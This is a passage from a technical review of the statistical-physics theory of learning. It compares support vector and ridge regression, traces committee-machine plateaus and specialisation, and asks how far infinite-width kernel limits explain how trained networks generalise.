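The tolerance thus shifts the over-fitting peak and lowers it, while a ridge only lowers it. Simulations matched the predicted training and test errors.

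Canatar and Chung also used the method to measure how precisely a layer of a neural network represents a quantity. They fed striped patterns of varying orientation, stripe width and phase to ResNets, a common type of image network, and decoded the orientation from the hidden layers. Precision improved with depth in networks with random weights, but peaked in the middle layers of networks trained on natural images. They report that the theory agreed well with these experiments despite the finite number of features.

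They then compared the best tolerance without a ridge against the best ridge without a tolerance, and ridge regression had the lower error throughout. In the example above, the equations give an error of 0.52 for the best ridge and 0.60 for the best tolerance at two examples per feature, and 0.41 against 0.51 at five. The comparison covers only this simple model and tunes one parameter at a time. A student that tuned both would do at least as well as ridge regression, which is the special case τ = 0.

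### Why the ranking reverses

Canatar and Chung explain their result by the training error. Support vector regression stops learning once every example is inside the tube, while ridge regression always has some training error left and continues to learn finer details. The maximum-margin classifier also stops once it satisfies its constraints, but it outperforms squared-error fitting in its comparison, and the two results differ because of the noise.

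With noise-free labels, the examples near the boundary confine the teacher's hyperplane to a narrow range, and the maximum-margin machine relies on these examples. Squared-error fitting also forces the outputs of distant examples towards ±1, which creates the noise that slows its learning.

In regression with Gaussian noise, every example is an equally good measurement, and squared-error fitting averages over all of them. The tube discards most of this information. The examples at its edges are mainly those with the largest noise, and the tube must widen as examples are added. At five examples per feature, the best tolerance leaves an effective load of about 0.8. In this model the best ridge also gives the Bayesian posterior mean for a teacher with random Gaussian weights, so no method can have a lower average error.

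The result would change with a different kind of noise. Suppose someone measures a constant n times with noise uniform between −τ and τ. The average of the measurements has an error of order 1/√n, while the midpoint between the largest and the smallest has an error of order 1/n. The extreme measurements are then the most informative, which favours fitting with a tube.

In classification, noise can remove the support vector machine's advantage, but only for smooth targets. If Gaussian noise is added to f before taking the sign, the ridge classifier's error above the noise floor falls with exponent 2bt/(1 + 2bt). This is twice the noise-free exponent, because a small angle between the learned function and f now adds error proportional to the angle's square. For support vector machines with a tuned soft margin, Cui and colleagues found in numerical experiments that the exponent changes to b/(1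 + b) at large n. The two exponents are equal at r = ½. For smoother targets, the ridge classifier's error would fall faster, with exponent 4/5 against 2/3 for b = 2 and r = 1. For rougher targets, which include all four image tasks above, the support vector machine would keep its advantage, with exponent 2/3 against 1/2 for b = 2 and r = ¼. This comparison is tentative because the support vector exponent was measured rather than derived.

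## Multilayer networks compared with their kernel limits

A kernel machine learns how much weight to give each of a fixed set of features, while a network with a hidden layer also learns the features. The network's training is not convex, and its error can drop suddenly once there are a few examples per weight. If the hidden layer becomes infinitely wide under the usual scaling of the weights, the features no longer change during training and the network becomes a kernel machine.

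### The committee machine

The committee machine is one of the simplest networks with this behaviour. Its k hidden units are perceptrons, and its output is their majority vote:

y = sign[Σ_j sign(w_j·x)].

The teacher is another committee machine with k random weight vectors. The inputs have d independent components, and k is much smaller than d. The load α is the number of examples per weight.

In the tree version, no two hidden units share an input. Schwarze and Hertz found in *Statistical Mechanics of Learning in a Large Committee Machine* that the tree version's error falls smoothly as 1.25/α, twice the error of a perceptron under Gibbs learning.

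In the fully connected version, every unit sees every input, so swapping two hidden units leaves the output unchanged. When the number of examples is of order d, there are too few to distinguish the teacher's units, so each student unit has the same small overlap with every teacher unit and the error levels off. According to the review *Neural networks* (2023), committee machines behave just like linear models at this stage.

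The plateau has the same cause as in kernel machines. The linear part of a sign function accounts for a fraction c = 2/π of its variance, and the linear parts of the k teacher units sum to one linear function with d coefficients. For large k, the plateau formulas for the quadratic support vector machine therefore apply with c = 2/π. They give (1/π) arccos c = 0.28 for a student drawn at random from those that fit the training data, and (1/π) arccos √c = 0.206 for a student that has learnt only the linear part.

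Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018) report a plateau of 0.28 in *The committee machine*. They define the error as half the squared error of the posterior mean, which equals the misclassification rate of one student drawn from the posterior. Schwarze and Hertz initially obtained a plateau of 0.206 from the annealed approximation, which averages Z instead of log Z and becomes exact when training is very noisy. In their later replica calculation, *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*, they found that the plateau falls as the training noise rises.

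### Specialisation

With enough examples, each student unit aligns with one teacher unit. For k = 2 and Gaussian weights, Aubin and colleagues find that this specialisation begins continuously at n ≈ 2.04d, or about one example per weight. For large k it happens suddenly at α ≈ 7.65, where the optimal error drops from the plateau and then decays as 1.25/α. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* similarly reports that, for networks trained at high temperature, the transition is continuous with two hidden units and sudden with three or more.

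The jump comes from a competition between the fit to the data and the number of students available. Suppose the student already knows the teacher's linear part, and let q be the additional overlap between each student unit and its own teacher unit. For large k, the error formula of Aubin and colleagues becomes

ε = (1/π) arccos[(2/π)(1 − q + arcsin q)],

which is 0.28 at q = 0 and zero at q = 1. For small q, the expression in square brackets grows only as q³/(3π). But restricting the student to an overlap q lowers the logarithm of the available volume by about q²/4 per weight. Close to q = 0 this quadratic cost outweighs the cubic gain at any fixed α, so the unspecialised state is always a local optimum. At larger q the gain grows with α while the cost stays the same, so the specialised state eventually becomes the better one.

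A training algorithm that starts from random weights can therefore stay on the plateau long after the optimal student has left it. Schwarze and Hertz estimate that the escape time of a stochastic algorithm grows exponentially with network size. Aubin and colleagues analysed approximate message passing, which they expect to be the best polynomial-time algorithm. For large k, its generalisation error stays at 0.28 at least until n reaches the order of k²d, whereas the optimal student needs only about 7.65kd examples to leave the plateau.

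The algorithm can also fall short of the best possible generalisation with two hidden units if all weights are +1 or −1. Perfect generalisation is possible from n ≈ 1.54d, but message passing needs about 1.99d. Aubin and colleagues proved the underlying replica formula under one technical assumption. The claim that no efficient algorithm can close this gap rests on the belief that message passing is the best of them.

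Schwarze and Hertz also used backpropagation to train a small network with 45 inputs and three hidden units with smooth outputs. Over 50 runs, the average error first approached a plateau and then fell smoothly to zero. This smooth average combined runs that were stuck in the unspecialised state with runs that were close to the teacher.

Kernel machines have plateaus too, but their training is convex, so it cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Hidden units make training non-convex. The internal representation of a training set is the outputs of all hidden units on all examples. If it is fixed, each hidden unit has to solve an ordinary perceptron problem, and the weights that do so form a convex region. But a committee machine outputs the majority vote of its hidden units, and many internal representations produce the same votes, so the weights that classify every training example correctly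 occupy many such regions. Monasson and Zecchina, in *Learning and Generalization Theories of Large Committee–Machines*, extended Gardner's method to include these representations and used it to explain why the VC dimension is irrelevant to how a committee machine typically generalises.

### Infinitely wide networks

Now let the number of hidden units grow instead. A network with one hidden layer of width k computes

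f(x) = (1/√k) Σ_j v_j σ(w_j·x/√d),

where σ is the activation function and v_j are the output weights. If all weights are random and independent, f(x) is a sum of k independent terms. By the central limit theorem, its values at any set of inputs become jointly Gaussian as k → ∞, with covariance

K(x, x′) = ⟨σ(w·x/√d) σ(w·x′/√d)⟩_w

if the output weights have variance 1. So the untrained network is a draw from a Gaussian process, and Bayesian training turns into Gaussian process regression with this kernel. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*, trace the result to work by Neal and by Williams in 1996, which others later extended to deep networks.

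Gradient descent leads to a different kernel. Let θ_p be the network's weights. Under continuous gradient descent on half the sum of squared errors, the output changes as

df(x)/dt = −Σ_μ Θ(x, x_μ) [f(x_μ) − y_μ], with Θ(x, x′) = Σ_p (∂f(x)/∂θ_p)(∂f(x′)/∂θ_p).

Jacot and colleagues defined the neural tangent kernel, Θ, as *An Empirical Analysis of the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2022) recounts. Θ generally changes during training, but in a very wide network many small weight changes add up to the required change in output, and each weight moves only by an amount of order 1/√k. With k = 10,000 hidden units, that is about 1% of its initial size. The features therefore hardly change, Θ stays constant, and training converges to kernel regression without a ridge, apart from a contribution from the random initial output. *Neural Tangents* (2019) presents a software library that derives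 such kernels automatically for many architectures.

The learning curves of kernel machines therefore apply to infinitely wide networks, and so do their limits. When σ is the sign function and all inputs have length √d, the covariance is

K(x, x′) = (2/π) arcsin(x·x′/d).

Its power series puts 64% of the kernel's variance in degree 1, 11% in degree 3 and 5% in degree 5. The vote of a large random committee machine has the same shares, so one can compare the infinite-width kernel with a committee student on the same teacher. A kernel learns the vote one degree at a time:

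| Parts of the vote that the student knows exactly | Order of examples a kernel needs | Misclassification rate |
|---|---|---|
| Degree 1 | d | 21% |
| Degrees 1 and 3 | d³ | 17% |
| Degrees 1, 3 and 5 | d⁵ | 15% |

An input with d = 1,000 components has about 166 million products of three different components. If the large-k formula held for k = 10, a committee student could specialise after about 76,500 examples.

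The kernel learns slowly because it treats all directions in input space alike. A rule of degree L may depend on the input through a single direction, which takes only d numbers to describe, but the kernel still has to estimate a separate coefficient for each of the roughly d^L/L! modes of that degree. A network can align a hidden unit with the relevant direction and learn many coefficients at once, if its training algorithm finds that direction.

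### When a linear student is already optimal

The advantage of learning features depends on having enough data. Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala (2023), in *Optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*, studied teachers with one or more hidden layers, random Gaussian weights and widths proportional to d. With n also proportional to d, their replica calculation replaces the whole network by

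y = √ρ B·x/√d + √ε_r ξ,

where B is a vector of random weights, ρ is the strength of the linear part and ξ is Gaussian noise of variance 1. The noise stands for everything nonlinear in the teacher.

Ridge regression with ridge ε_r/ρ then reaches the Bayes-optimal error. Even a Bayesian student with the teacher's exact architecture can do no better. Kernel regression is equally good if its ridge δ satisfies

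(δ + κ_*²)/κ_1² = ε_r/ρ,

where κ_1² and κ_*² are the linear and nonlinear parts of the kernel. This is the matching of effective noise levels that Sollich found for a wrong prior. If the kernel is much more nonlinear than the teacher, the best ridge is negative, and in one example it was about −0.24. Training remains convex because the kernel's nonlinear part already acts as a ridge.

In simulations with 500 inputs and a teacher of width 700, a trained network of width 1,500 did not beat this limit. For classification, logistic regression came within about 0.0001 of the optimal error. The calculation assumes that the outputs of different posterior samples are jointly Gaussian and that no hidden unit specialises. Cui and colleagues state both assumptions as conjectures.

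In *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Li and Sompolinsky (2020) integrated out the weights of a deep network one layer at a time, starting from the output. Each step renormalises the kernel that describes the remaining layers. The method is exact for linear units, and they extended it heuristically to ReLU units, which output max(0, z). A deep linear network computes a linear function, but its learning is nonlinear because its layers are multiplied together. Barbier and colleagues summarise this and later work as showing that fully connected networks learn features only to a limited extent when n is proportional to the width. The network is then equivalent to a kernel method with the best ridge.

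### Quadratically many examples

A network with d inputs and a width proportional to d has on the order of d² weights. With that many examples, training can in principle determine all the weights, while a kernel method still learns only the linear and quadratic parts of the rule.

Cui and colleagues tested this with a teacher of 30 inputs and 20 ReLU units, which has 620 weights. They trained a student network of 30 hidden units with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, and compared it with ridge regression and an infinite-width ReLU kernel, each with its best ridge penalty. In the table, the value for ridge regression is the share of a ReLU unit's variance above degree 1, and the value for kernel regression is the share above degree 2. The network's value comes from its measured squared error of about 0.00001.

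| Student | What it can learn from about d² examples | Share of the teacher's variance missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | Linear part | 27% |
| Kernel regression | Linear and quadratic parts | 3.3% |
| Trained network | Nearly everything | about 0.003% |

The kernel's measured error was about a thousand times the network's, in line with these values. The next part of a ReLU function has degree 4, and there are about 41,000 modes of that degree in 30 dimensions. The kernel would have to learn a coefficient for each of them to improve further.

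A theory of this regime had been an open problem for decades. Barbier and colleagues proposed one in 2025 for a Bayesian student with one hidden layer that knows the teacher's architecture and noise level. Let s_ℓ be the variance of the activation function in degree ℓ, and let the output weights v have mean 0 and variance 1. After subtracting the noise in the test outputs, the error is

ε = s_2(1 − R_2) + Σ_(ℓ≥3) s_ℓ (1 − ⟨v² Q(v)^ℓ⟩).

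R_2 measures how well the student has learnt the teacher's quadratic part, and Q(v) is the overlap between the weights of matching student and teacher units with output weight v. The formula omits the linear part because the student has already learnt it perfectly. The higher-degree parts act as noise while Q(v) is zero, but the student's estimates of them all improve together once it is positive. An overlap of 0.9 in every unit recovers 73% of the cubic part and 59% of the degree-5 part, whereas a kernel has to learn the two separately.

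Before specialisation, the student fits the best quadratic approximation to the teacher. Its error does not depend on whether the teacher's hidden weights are Gaussian or binary. This phase already involves some feature learning. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network does better here than kernel ridge regression. The quadratic part is a d × d matrix built from the weights of k hidden units, and the student can use the distribution of its eigenvalues. A tanh network has no quadratic part, so its error stays flat until the units specialise.

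Hidden units with large output weights specialise first because they affect the output most. If the output weights take two sizes, there are two transitions, and if all are equal, there is one collective transition. With Gaussian output weights, the transitions form a continuous sequence. In a tanh network whose width was half its input dimension d, with output weights of two sizes, the units with the smaller weights became learnable at about 5d² examples, and the error fell only slightly further.

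In a network with two hidden layers, according to the equations, the second layer can specialise, meaning align with the teacher, only after the first has begun to do so. In one tanh network with Gaussian output weights, the second layer began to specialise at about 2.8d² training examples. The student can also learn part of the product of the two weight matrices before it learns either matrix separately. A kernel limit of the same network has no such order because its hidden layers never learn.

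Barbier and colleagues tested the theory with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an algorithm that draws weights from the posterior. At d = 150, the optimal network, with 11,325 weights, had a lower error than ridge regression on 33,750 random features. But the simulated students started close to the teacher's weights, so these tests measure the best possible error rather than the error from training from scratch. The theory also worked, except at small n, when the inputs were shrunken MNIST images, but the labels came from a random network.

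The formulas are not proved, but Barbier and colleagues conjecture that they are exact for one hidden layer if the activation has no quadratic part. For a purely quadratic activation, where a rigorous result exists, the theory seems to wrongly predict specialisation in narrower networks, although its free energy is within about 1% of the correct value. Barbier and colleagues cannot rule out that numerical errors cause the discrepancy.

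### Can training find the specialised state?

From random starting weights, both Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Adam quickly reached the unspecialised solution and stayed there for a long time. When the output weights took only a few discrete values, the escape time grew exponentially with d. The tests were inconclusive for Gaussian output weights. The committee machine has a similar trap. In both cases, the gain from aligning a unit is cubic in the overlap when there is no quadratic part, but here it is multiplied by the square of the unit's output weight, v², so a unit with a large output weight faces a lower barrier.

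The near-perfect student of Cui and colleagues is consistent with this. Their teacher had only 30 inputs, so even a time that grows exponentially with the number of inputs can be short. The teacher's output weights were also Gaussian.

Wider students had lower error on the plateau, up to a point, but did not specialise any sooner. For a ReLU teacher with equal output weights, a student of the same width trained with Adam levelled off at twice the error of the unspecialised Bayesian solution. A single posterior sample has the same error, because its random deviation from the posterior mean adds as much error as the uncertainty about the teacher. Averaging s samples lowers the factor from 2 to (s + 1)/s. A student five times as wide as the teacher reached about 1.2 times the Bayesian error, as if it were averaging five samples.

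Training can follow the optimal theory more closely in narrower networks. *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025) studies networks with many hidden units but far more inputs and again finds specialisation when n is proportional to the number of weights. Its formulas accurately predicted the test errors of networks trained by ordinary and noisy gradient descent, for both regression and classification.

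### How much do kernels explain?

On real data, whether a network generalises better than its kernel limit depends on the architecture. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, 2020) compared trained networks with their infinite-width kernels in a large set of experiments. The kernels did better than fully connected networks of finite width but worse than convolutional ones, which apply the same small filters across an image. The kernel from the Gaussian process limit often did better than the neural tangent kernel. Averaging the outputs of several trained networks brought them closer to the infinite-width prediction, while large learning rates and weight decay made the networks behave differently from their kernel limits.

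These results support kernel theory as an account of fully connected networks, at least at the dataset sizes used in 2020. Cui and colleagues cite similar evidence that networks only marginally outperform kernels on several benchmarks with small training sets, which fits their result for n proportional to d. The theory is less convincing for convolutional networks, which Barbier and colleagues note can learn more informative features even when n grows only in proportion to their width.

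*Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (2020) cites arguments that the infinite-width limit cannot explain the success of deep networks. One reason for doubt is that the neural tangent kernel stops depending on the data as depth goes to infinity, which suggests poor generalisation. That objection concerns extremely deep networks. The failure at n ∼ d² is more serious because it already occurs with one hidden layer. Barbier and colleagues consider the n ∼ d² regime relevant to large language models, since computing power is used most efficiently when parameters and training data increase in equal proportion.

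An infinitely wide network can still learn features, however. The kernel limit assumes a factor 1/√k in front of the output. Mean-field scaling uses 1/k instead, so each hidden unit has to change by a finite amount to fit the data, even when k is infinite. The trained network can still be equivalent to a kernel machine, but training has adapted the kernel to the task. The kernel's modes depend on the labels, so one cannot calculate the learning curve from the spectrum of the untrained network's kernel.
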